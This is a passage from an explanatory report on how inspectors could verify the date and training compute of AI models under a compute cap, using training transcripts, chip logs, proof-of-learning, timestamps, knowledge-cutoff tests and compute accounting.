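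The full record, called a training transcript, contains the code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints. The settings include the random seed, a number used to generate all the run's random choices. If the transcript is accurate, an inspector can load any checkpoint, train it on the data listed for the next stretch, and get a result very close to the next checkpoint.

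### Chips that log the weights they hold

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses transcripts to detect forbidden training runs. A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers divide its weights among many. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software pauses it at random moments, copies its share of the weights and computes a hash of the copy. In the main example, this happens about once every ten days. The owner keeps the copy, and the hash goes either into memory that only the built-in software can write to or to a server the inspectorate trusts. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load other weights beforehand.

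Inspectors later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the owner must supply the transcript of the run it came from. The inspectorate checks that the transcript is valid and leads to the logged weights, and can then work out how much compute the run used. One chip's share of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same share.

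A large run uses many chips, and a single hash can expose it. Shavit's formula gives about 7,600 chip inspections a year for a limit of 10^24 FLOP and an owner with 100,000 H100 chips, if inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a run of at least twice the limit within 30 days of its end. For a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 inspections a year would be enough. Shavit estimates that enforcing a limit of about 10^25 FLOP on ten million more powerful chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The MIRI draft's cap is ten times lower, so enforcing it would take roughly ten times as many inspectors.

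If the chip sends the hash of the weights to the inspectorate's server at once, the server can record when it arrived, and the developer can't change that date. If the hash stays on the chip, it shows only that the chip held those weights at some time before the inspection, unless the chip has a clock its owner can't alter.

Shavit's scheme can't date the models that a cap would exempt, because the chips that trained them logged nothing. It would help by making new runs visible, since a developer who trained a model on monitored chips after the cutoff would leave hashes of its weights behind and could not present it as an old model. This works only for monitored chips. Shavit notes that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and that some chips would have to be exempt because they do other work, such as climate modelling, that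 inspectors can't easily distinguish from training.

### Proof-of-learning

Chip logs are useful only if inspectors can tell a true transcript from a false one. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this, designed for disputes over who owns a model. Unlike a thief, who has only the finished weights, the real owner also has a record of the training that produced them.

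During training, the owner saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and records which data went into each step, along with a hash of those data. An inspector who receives this record first runs a statistical test to check whether the starting weights are as random as the owner claims. If the run started from an earlier model, the owner must also supply the record of that model, and so on back to a random start. The inspector then measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints. Honest training usually moves the weights in small steps, so a false record is more likely to show up as an unusually large step. The inspector therefore re-runs the stretches with the largest movements in each pass over the data and compares the results with the owner's checkpoints.

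The comparison must allow for small differences. Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on 50,000 images for 200 passes over the data. When they repeated the ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights, data order and settings, the distance between the final weights and the originals was 0.955 times the distance between independently trained models. Chips that work in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the differences accumulate. When they re-ran a single step, this ratio was only 0.001. The difference remained well below the distance between independent models even when they re-ran about a full pass over the data, so the checkpoints that developers normally save can be enough.

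The test of the starting weights was also sensitive. On average, it detected that the weights were no longer random after seven training steps for ResNet-20 and one for ResNet-50, when the models were still barely better than guessing.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as the original training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey, reports that later researchers found ways to generate false proofs with little computation, and that a full remedy may depend on a better understanding of how training works. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains one weakness. An inspector measures the difference between two sets of weights as a single distance, and more than one checkpoint can lie within the permitted distance. Re-running a stretch of training can therefore show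 that the next checkpoint is plausible but can't prove that the original computation produced it.

Under a compute cap, a developer trying to deceive the inspectorate is better equipped than a thief. The developer trained the model, has the true transcript, and might spend more than the original run cost to produce a false one. Shavit therefore asks for a stricter test that accepts only the original transcript or one very close to it, and leaves the design of a provably secure test to future research.

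### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made a first attempt at that stricter test. Their protocol has six steps:

1. The developer hashes every item in the training data, joins the hashes with a number of the developer's choice, and hashes the result. This gives the random seed.
2. A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer sets aside the last items in that order and doesn't train on them.
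3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. The inspector receives the data, settings and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and checks that the starting weights and data order follow from it.
5. For each segment between two checkpoints, the inspector takes a small sample of the data and tests whether the model briefly fits it better than other data.
6. The inspector re-runs every segment that looks suspicious, and some chosen at random, and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

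The seed prevents the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or fitting the data to a desired result. Changing one bit of the data changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the data. To design an item that pushes the weights in a particular direction, a developer would need to know the weights at the point when the model reaches that item. The developer can't know this in advance, because the order depends on the finished dataset.

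Step 5 relies on the fact that a language model usually fits a passage best at the first checkpoint after training on it, and that the fit then fades. The inspector measures the model's loss, which is higher the worse it predicts a text, and subtracts the loss on the sampled passage from the average loss on the data held out from training. A positive result means that the model fits the passage better than text it has never seen. If the developer invented a checkpoint, or trained on data other than what the transcript lists, this better fit should be missing.

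For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They then tested four kinds of false transcript. When a transcript switched from one run to another, the weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no sign of having memorized the data listed before that point. When they calculated intermediate checkpoints instead of training them, those checkpoints lacked the usual fit to recent data. The tests also consistently distinguished honest segments from ones that had skipped as little as 5 percent of the listed data.

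Extra training on undeclared data was harder to find, because an inspector can't test a model's memory of data that nobody has listed. Re-running a segment did reveal it: the recorded weights differed noticeably from the re-run's when the segment had included 50 percent more data from the same source, or just 5 percent more from a different source, computer code. The weights had also moved unusually far in those segments, so an inspector could tell which ones to check. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still go undetected.

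Not counting any re-running of training, the tests take 1.3 percent of the compute used for training. The inspector makes four measurements on samples of 1 percent of the data, and each takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text. The fit to recent data also appeared in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. It was clearer in larger models, although it seemed weaker towards the end of training. Choi and colleagues say their tests deal with all the practical attacks on proof-of-learning published by then, but they call the tests heuristics and don't claim to have proved them secure.

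### How much re-running is enough

An inspector who re-runs only a sample of segments may miss a false record. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, calculated the probability of catching one when the developer signs a single hash that covers the whole transcript. If five of a run's 2,500 segments are false and an inspector re-runs 50 at random, the inspector will miss all five about 90 percent of the time. If 250 are false, the chance of missing them all falls to about half a percent.

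Berghoff adds that the number of steps in a segment could be false. A segment recorded as 1,000 steps might contain 50,000, and only re-running it would prove this. For a compute cap, hidden steps matter more than the missing pictures or passages that the other tests look for, because the steps use compute. An inspector is more likely to catch them by re-running the segments in which the weights moved furthest, but Berghoff doesn't regard this as a reliable safeguard.

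When a developer fine-tunes an exempt model, the inspectorate can avoid the problem by re-running all of the fine-tuning. The MIRI draft allows 10^23 FLOP of further training, which 1,000 H100-equivalents could do in about 28 hours. The inspectorate could restart from the recorded weights at every checkpoint so that rounding differences don't accumulate. A developer who had used a hundred times the declared compute would then almost certainly fail to produce a transcript that passed.

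The protocol of Choi and colleagues assumes that the model trains on a fixed set of data. Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards its successes, so the model generates its own training data as it goes. The protocol doesn't cover this, because the developer can't derive a seed from data that don't exist yet. Inspectors could still re-run the recorded steps, but without the protection that the seed provides.

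### Why a valid transcript does not give a date

Suppose a cap takes effect on 1 January. In February a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on data from the previous autumn, keeps a complete transcript, and later claims that the run took place in November. The seed matches the data, the model fits recent passages best, and each re-run segment ends where it should. Everything in the transcript is true except the date, but the tests would give the same results whenever the run took place, because none of them uses the date.

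To show when the run took place, the developer must send a hash of each checkpoint to an outside timestamping service as training proceeds, because it could write any date in its own logs. A developer who saved 1,000 checkpoints during a twelve-day run would send a hash about every 17 minutes. For a model of 2 terabytes, several machines would have to share the hashing to keep up.

Jia and colleagues mention that an owner could timestamp the record or publish it in a public ledger, but their aim was to stop a thief from claiming to have published first. Settling an ownership dispute only requires knowing which of two records came earlier, whereas an inspectorate enforcing a cap has to compare the record with a fixed date. A record that the developer assembles and timestamps in June does not prove that the model was trained by the previous December.

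Shavit suggests that developers also commit to their data and settings at the start of a run, so that they can't later write a transcript to suit the result. This is useful, but it doesn't show when the training happened, because a company could timestamp a complete plan in December and carry it out in February. It could even timestamp hundreds of plans, since each takes almost no effort. A timestamped hash of the five-hundredth checkpoint is better evidence, because nobody can compute that hash without first doing the training that leads to the checkpoint.

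| What the developer can show | How the model was made | What it proves about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript without timestamps | Yes, within the limits of the tests | The weights existed when the inspectorate received them |
| Final weights timestamped before the cutoff, no transcript | No | The final weights are old |
| Data and settings timestamped before the cutoff, checkpoints not | Yes, within the limits of the tests | Only the plan is old |
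| Transcript with every checkpoint timestamped during the run | Yes, within the limits of the tests | Each checkpoint existed by its timestamp |

For a finished model on the register, the transcript adds only an estimate of the training compute. It is more useful for a run that was unfinished at the cutoff. If the run of 10^26 FLOP began on 26 December, the last timestamp before the cutoff would identify the exempt checkpoint, and the transcript would show that training it had taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Any later training would count against the allowance. If the law instead depended on when a run passed the cap, timestamped checkpoints would show a date by which it had done so.

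### A developer who kept no dated checkpoints

An honest company might finish training a 10^26 FLOP model in November, delete the intermediate checkpoints to free up storage, and keep the final weights, the code and a list of its training data. If it registered the final weights by 1 January, it can prove they existed by then, although nobody can confirm how much compute it used. If it didn't, it can't use a transcript of the training run to prove the date instead.

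To replace the missing checkpoints, the company would have to repeat the run. That would take another 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, so it would be illegal. It would also fail, because a full repetition wouldn't produce the same weights. Inspectors could test whether the final weights fit the data that the company lists as its most recent. A good fit would support the company's account of the order of its data, but wouldn't show when it trained the model. Even if the company had kept every checkpoint, so that inspectors could check the full transcript, it couldn't prove the transcript's age without timestamps.

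Shavit compares the scheme to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. That inference is reasonable for runs that begin after a law requires developers to keep transcripts. Developers had no such duty before the cutoff, so a missing transcript is weak evidence that a company is dishonest. Without a transcript, evidence of the model's age would have to come from outside the run, such as the age of its data or records of the chips.

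Companies that expect a cap could avoid this position. Shavit proposed in 2023 that responsible developers voluntarily publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, to show that the method works and to start an industry standard. A company that published hashes of its runs before a cutoff would have a public record of their dates, though the hashes would not rule out other models trained in secret.

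### Storage and the cost of checking

For a model of 2 terabytes, 1,000 checkpoints take up 2 petabytes. To resume a run accurately, a developer must usually also save running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, and Berghoff estimates that this doubles the total. Four petabytes would fill a few hundred hard drives, which cost little compared with the chips. But a dispute over a model's date may arise years later, and developers must keep the transcript until then. The inspectorate could shorten the storage period by checking transcripts in the first months after the cutoff, recording the results and allowing developers to delete the checkpoints.

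Checking a large run also takes a lot of computation. Re-running 5 percent of a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times what the MIRI draft allows for a whole training run. A cap would have to exempt this work, and the exemption would be fairly safe because re-running only reproduces checkpoints that already exist. The cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish in about 14 hours, but an inspectorate with 1,000 would need 58 days. With perhaps a hundred models to check, the inspectorate would have to re-run only the most doubtful ones.

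Inspectors may not have suitable chips if a developer used its own special design. Choi and colleagues suggest letting the developer re-run the chosen segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The inspector would then pick one of the shorter segments and repeat the request until the remaining segment is small enough to check independently.

### Re-running in a mutually trusted data centre

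A transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want, including the data, the methods and the weights. Jia and colleagues reduce this exposure by letting the owner publish only hashes of the data and reveal just the items the inspector needs for re-running. This protects little when a model is trained on each item many times. If an inspector re-runs a tenth of each pass over the data, they will have seen practically every item after 200 passes. Language models are often trained on most of their data only about once, so re-running 5 percent of the run would reveal about 5 percent of the data. But the inspector would still see full checkpoints, and one late checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished model.

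Shavit proposes a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. At first, the developer gives the inspectorate only hashes of the training transcript. Later, the developer loads the transcript itself into the cluster, where a program checks it against the hashes, re-runs a sample of the training, and tests whether the run obeyed the rules. The inspectorate learns the result but doesn't see the data.

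*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers re-running training as a check between states that don't trust each other. It calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and lists it among the mechanisms whose development must start early. It also says that most of the verification methods it examines need years of research. Cankaya's sealed room, designed for checking models in use, gives some idea of what such a facility would look like, but it too exists only on paper. Researchers have shown that re-running works in ordinary laboratories on small models, such as GPT-2 with 124 million weights, but neither proposal reports any test in a facility that rival states both trust.

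### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle prove that "these hashed data and these settings produced these hashed weights" while keeping the data, settings and weights secret. No one would need to trust a shared building or the computers in it.

The difficulty is the amount of computation a proof takes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that the largest training proof so far covers one step of fine-tuning on OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, and took about 250 seconds. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Earlier work had proved complete training runs for image models with tens of millions of weights. A frontier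 run takes millions of steps on models many times larger than OPT-13B.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training. At that rate, proving a twelve-day run would keep the same cluster busy for about 16,000 years. Existing methods also prove a slightly different calculation from the one that took place. They need exact arithmetic, so they first convert the model to a simpler number format, whereas AI chips round their results at every step.

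In one proposed design, the developer publishes a hash of the model's architecture, data and starting weights before training. During the run, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step and publish the hashes in a chain, while devices on the network cables independently record the traffic between groups of chips. An inspector then picks steps at random, and the developer recalculates each one and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results agree with the published hashes and the recorded traffic. This should take far less computation than proving the whole run, because the proof covers only samples of the calculation and checks the results instead of repeating the work.

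Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. Most of this comes from forcing the chips to give identical results each time, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. The estimate for the whole system is a projection, since nobody has built it. They think a working prototype is possible within about 36 months and list thirteen problems that researchers must solve first. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.

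Like an ordinary transcript, a zero-knowledge proof that a run followed its declared plan doesn't show when the run took place. In this design, the evidence of the date would come from hashes that the developer publishes during training, because outsiders can see when they appear. If the cutoff came before such a system was ready, no exempt model would have these hashes, and the system could monitor only later runs, for example to show that they stayed below the cap.

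## Dating a model from its training data

Even if a developer published no hashes during training, the traces that the training data left in the model can help date it, as can the data itself if the developer still has it. The developer can make a fixed copy of the dataset before the cutoff so that inspectors can later compare the model with it. Inspectors can also ask the model about events after the cutoff to look for proof that it was trained later.

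### A dataset fixed before the cutoff

A dataset snapshot is a copy of all the data for a run on a given day. The developer hashes the snapshot and sends the hash to a timestamping service. A snapshot of 15 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, would take up 60 terabytes, which one machine could hash in about 17 hours.

Suppose the cap takes effect on 1 January. A developer registers a snapshot of its training data on 20 December and shows the inspectorate a model in June. If the model can recite a long passage that isn't in the snapshot, the developer must have used other data too. But if everything the model recites is in the snapshot, the training could still have taken place months after the snapshot was registered, because the snapshot, like a timestamped training plan, shows only that the data existed in December.

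The snapshot shows the earliest that training could have ended. If the model learned from a document written on 19 December, its training ended after that day, which left the developer less than two weeks to finish lawfully. A snapshot that ends in June leaves more time, but it doesn't prove that the developer finished in that time.

### Testing whether a model saw a text

The inspectorate also needs to know whether the model was trained on the snapshot. If the developer kept intermediate checkpoints, inspectors can use the fact that a model briefly fits data better just after training on it. For a finished model, researchers use membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to distinguish a model's predictions on its training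 data from its predictions on other data. Newer tests for language models measure the probability the model assigns to a passage. One of them, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the 20 percent of tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

Membership inference tests are weak evidence in a dispute. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests often flag items that closely resemble the training data as part of it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) add in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that convincing evidence requires a known rate of false alarms. Measuring that rate would require versions of the model trained without the disputed text, and retraining a large model for this purpose is too expensive.

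The problem is worse when the texts come from different periods. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, studied statements and minutes from the committee that sets US interest rates. They could check the Min-K% test on one of their models, OLMo-2, because anyone can search its pre-training data. The data contained distinctive phrases from 68 percent of the documents released up to 2021 and from none of those released from 2023 onwards. The last match was a statement of 2 November 2022, a year before the cutoff in the model's documentation. Min-K% distinguished statements from minutes in 83 percent of pairs. But among documents of the same type and year, it distinguished those in the data from those outside it in only 54 percent of pairs (guessing gives 50). An inspector who compared a model's scores on December and February texts might therefore only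 be measuring a change in style or subject.

Zhang and colleagues consider three other kinds of proof sound: extracting training text from the model, watermarking the data, and testing for canaries, artificial texts planted in the data. They are concerned with lawsuits over training data, but an inspectorate could adapt canaries to date a model. After the cutoff, it would generate 1,000 random strings, publish one of them, chosen at random, on websites that developers often collect, and keep the rest secret. A model not trained on the published string would have a one in 1,000 chance of rating it the most probable of the set. If a model did this for several sets, it must have been trained after the inspectorate published the strings. A model that failed this test could still be new, because its developer might not have collected those pages, or the model might not have memorized a string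 that appeared only a few times.

### Where a model's knowledge stops

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date on which a model's training data end, which is different from the legal cutoff in a compute cap. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues showed that the stated date can be misleading. They measured how well models predicted monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, and called the date of the version a model predicted best its effective cutoff. Three models trained on the Pile, an open dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, did best on the versions from that month. The RedPajama models did best on versions from 2019, although their data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023. This can happen because new collections of web pages contain many old pages, and deduplication programs often miss slightly different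 versions of the same article.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. Nobody could have reliably answered these questions before the events happened. Another model marks each answer from 0 to 2, and its marks agreed closely with those of two human markers. A program then looks for dates at which the average score changes abruptly.

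| Model | Released | Knowledge cutoff stated by developer | Abrupt drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

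Many models have two drops, possibly because their developers added a smaller amount of newer data in a later phase. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. The smaller Llama model appears to be six months older than the larger one, although Meta states the same cutoff for both. The measured cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B is ten months earlier than the stated one. Asking the model for its cutoff was even less reliable, since it answered September 2021.

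If a backdated model had a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's, its knowledge could appear to stop just before a 1 January cutoff even though its training data ran to October. The drop shows where the model's knowledge becomes thin, but an inspectorate needs to find the latest event the model knows anything about, so it would do better to ask the model directly about events after the cutoff.

### An example with 200 questions

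Suppose a cap takes effect on 1 January. In June, inspectors write 200 questions about events since that date and ask them of a model whose owner says it finished training in November. The model answers 41 correctly. Whether this is suspicious depends on how many it could have got right by guessing.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often a model can guess the right answer. Pęzik and colleagues tested PLLuM, a version of Mistral Small 3.2 with further training, on 252 questions about events after its knowledge cutoff. It got full marks on 20, or 7.9 percent, through lucky guesses or marking errors. At a rate of 8 percent, the model in the example should get about 16 of the 200 questions right, and it would get 41 or more by chance only about twice in 100 million tests. But if it could guess 15 percent of the answers, it should get about 30 right, and it would get 41 or more about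 once in 45 tests.

That rate can be surprisingly high. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2 percent, telling them only the date. A model trained on text up to the end of 2011 distinguished strong from weak quarters between 2012 and 2024 in 60 percent of pairs. The researchers also asked whether the central bank had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. A series of models that couldn't have known the answers told the two apart in 79 percent of pairs. The researchers don't know how, and they drew no conclusions from that test.

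One recommended test is to give the same questions to other models that can't know the answers, and compare the scores. Under a cap, suitable models would be easy to find, because any model on the register predates the questions. If twenty registered models scored between 10 and 22, a score of 41 would be hard to explain as guessing. Inspectors would also have to allow for refusals. The original Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 questions about events from 2025 and got them all wrong, so its further-trained version may have scored higher only because it guessed more often. Inspectors could require an answer to every question, or compare the probabilities that each model gives to a fixed set of answers.

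If the score of 41 is reliable, the weights received some training after 1 January, and the owner's claim that they haven't changed since November is false. A score of 16 would not prove the claim.

### Why ignorance doesn't show that a model is old

Researchers already build new models from old text. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a classical Chinese model on books written before 1840, in 21 hours on one H100 chip. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of yearly models, each made by training the previous one on that year's text. Such models let researchers test forecasts without hindsight. A developer could likewise train a model in February on data collected up to November,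 and the model would lack only a few months of news.

A model may also have more recent information than its answers suggest. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had information about the reform. But when asked which province an old address is now in, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone in at most 11 percent of their answers. When the question included a date after the reform, the share rose to as much as 100 percent. Inspectors who left out the date could easily have concluded that these models were older than they were. Refusals can have the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4 declined about 95 percent of the questions on events after its last drop.

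Inspectors with access to the weights can avoid both problems by measuring how well the model predicts texts about different periods. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that ten models needed between 1.19 and 1.42 times as many bits to encode text from after their knowledge cutoffs as text from before. Liu found a similar ratio, 1.38, between events after 1840 and events up to 1820, while four modern general-purpose models showed almost no difference. But the rise was gradual and began in the 1820s, because most of the court records in the training data end in 1820. Liu concludes that the shape of this rise can't date a model by itself. The method could reveal that a model is years newer than claimed, but is probably too coarse to detect a difference of a month or two.

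### Models with web search or recent updates

Many AI products search the web before they answer, so a model trained years ago can describe yesterday's news. Such answers don't show what the model learned in training, so inspectors have to run the weights without web access, documents or saved notes from earlier conversations. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicts between their knowledge and a supplied text, uses a similar control. It first asks each model the questions without any text, because the date of an event is not enough to tell whether the model knows about it.

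A small update on recent news makes an old model harder to judge. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token. A developer who trains a trillion-weight model on a billion tokens of news therefore uses about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 6 percent of the MIRI draft's allowance for further training. The updated model might answer many questions about the spring correctly and still be lawful.

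Once the owner has declared such an update, the inspectorate would have to test the weights from before it. If those weights can also be used to answer questions about events in the spring, they are not what the owner claims.

### Texts with the wrong date

Liu first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu then dated the books again and removed later passages, but an audit still found later material, including four books (about 0.05 percent of the text) that may date from after 1840. Levine and colleagues also filtered their data, yet their model can produce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. As an example of how later text gets in, The Decoder describes a book from 1925 that gains a new preface in a 1960 edition.

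Such mistakes can't incriminate an honest developer under a cap, because a model that finished training in November can't have been trained on text written the following February, whatever date the text is given. Badly dated questions are a more likely source of false accusations. An article from February may report something that was already known in October, so an old model could answer a question about it correctly. Pęzik and colleagues rejected one question because it came from a story dated April 2022 but asked who had won a horse race in 2021. They checked 8,415 candidate questions by hand and kept only 1,713. An inspectorate would need to be as strict, and it should let the developer challenge the date of any fact that counts against the model.

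None of Liu's tests detected the misdated passages left in the model's training data. In a separate experiment, adding later court records and books equal to 2.7 percent of the training data clearly reduced the ratio between the two periods, from 1.33 to 1.16. A new model whose data contained only a little text from after the cutoff might therefore show no measurable sign of it.

### Texts written by later models

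Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. If the model that wrote the text is newer than the cutoff, it can pass on knowledge of recent events, even in text meant to be about something else. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription programs tended to insert modern facts into the team's old documents. The team also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge their model's answers during post-training, and a smaller version of the model wrote in lists afterward.

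Knowledge of a fact from after the cutoff proves that a model was trained later, whether it learned the fact from a newspaper or from another model. A writing style that resembles another model's is much weaker evidence, because several versions of that model may share the style and people who use them may pick it up in their own writing. A model's public release date is also a poor guide to when its style could first have spread, because the company that made it had it earlier and could have used its text to train others.

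Watermarked data might work better, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the sound kinds of proof. If AI companies began using a new watermark on the day of the cutoff, a model trained on enough of the marked text might carry a detectable trace. All the large companies would have to cooperate, and the method would miss models trained on unmarked text.

### The European summary of training content

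The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must complete it before they place a model on the EU market. The form has fields for the provider, the model, the types and overall size of the data, the version of the summary and the date of its last update. Providers must also give the latest date on which they acquired or collected training data, according to *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, a guide by the compliance company ISMS.online.

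If a provider trains the model on additional data, the summary may need updating. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the provider should update it every six months, or sooner if the new data change the summary significantly. The provider must date the update and publish it with the modified model.

If a provider's public summary of its training data includes data from after the cutoff, that contradicts a claim that the model was trained before it. An earlier date, like the date of a dataset snapshot, doesn't show when training took place, and the provider is the only source for it. Still, the provider is committed to a public account that can be checked against the model. If the summary puts the latest data in October and the model knows about events from the following February, either the summary is wrong or it describes a different model. A cap could also require a hash of the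 dataset, which would prevent the provider from later changing its account of which data it used.

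## Whether the chips could have done the run by the claimed date

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips can do little else in that time. An inspectorate can therefore test a claimed date by working out whether the developer had enough free chips, early enough, to finish the run. Researchers call this compute accounting. The evidence can include suppliers' delivery records, electricity bills and, if the developer rented chips, cloud invoices.

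### How long a run keeps its chips busy

The training compute of a run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, their utilization, and the duration of the run. Utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieves, is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 percent.

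An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 25,000 chips together perform 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 117 days, or 70 million chip-hours. The same run would take 78 days at 60 percent and 234 days at 20 percent. The MIRI draft's estimates in effect assume peak speed, at which 100,000 chips could finish the run in under twelve days. At 40 percent, they would need 29 days.

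Suppose the cap takes effect on 1 January and a developer says it finished this run on 31 December. For that to be true, the run must have started by 5 September, and the 25,000 chips must have done nothing else until it finished. To backdate a run, a developer would therefore need past records that show no other work on the chips during that period. If the logs show that the chips were training another model in October, the claim is false unless the developer used other chips.

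Delivery dates can also rule out a claim. If the chips arrived on 1 December, they could have performed only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year, even at 100 percent utilization. If they arrived on 1 November, the run would have needed 77 percent utilization, which is unusually high but not impossible. A cluster can be too small as well. With 2,000 chips, the run would take four years. Erben and colleagues estimate that current large runs take two to four months, and they doubt that any will last longer than a year.

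### Three old models on one cluster

Over 300 days, the 25,000 chips supply about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. If the developer claims to have trained three models of 10^26 FLOP on them in that time, the claims can't all be true, because three such runs take 351 days. Either other chips did some of the work, or at least one model is newer or took less compute than the developer says.

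An inspector who checked the models one at a time would miss this, because each run fits into 300 days on its own. But the balance test doesn't show which claim is false, and passing it shows only that the runs were possible. It also depends on estimated rates, as the critics' arithmetic on Hong Kong's ivory stock did.

### Two estimates and a 30 percent margin

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method uses the formula above. The architecture-based method counts the operations that training the model required. For many language models, it uses the earlier rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight for each token, so a model with a trillion weights trained on 16.7 trillion tokens took about 10^26 FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, the method counts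 only the weights that are active for each token.

To check a date, an inspector needs to estimate both how much compute the model needed, from its architecture, and how much the chips supplied, from the hardware records. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider has broken the reporting rules. Smaller mismatches are weaker evidence, because even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses.

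The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. This margin is reasonable for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, but it greatly weakens the balance test, because a model reported at 10^26 FLOP may have taken only 0.7 × 10^26.

| What the inspector assumes | Supply over 300 days (FLOP) | Compute for three models (FLOP) | Do the claims fit? |
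|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent utilization, compute as reported | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | No |
| 40 percent utilization, compute 30 percent lower | 2.6 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 60 percent utilization, compute as reported | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 20 percent utilization, compute 30 percent lower | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | No |

The three errors may not cancel out, since a developer would probably use the same method each time. To be sure of a verdict, the inspector has to make the assumptions that most favour the developer. At 60 percent utilization and 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP per model, five models fit into the 300 days, so the test would expose only a developer who claimed six or more. If reliable logs confirm that utilization was 40 percent, only three models fit, and the test would also expose a developer who claimed four or five.

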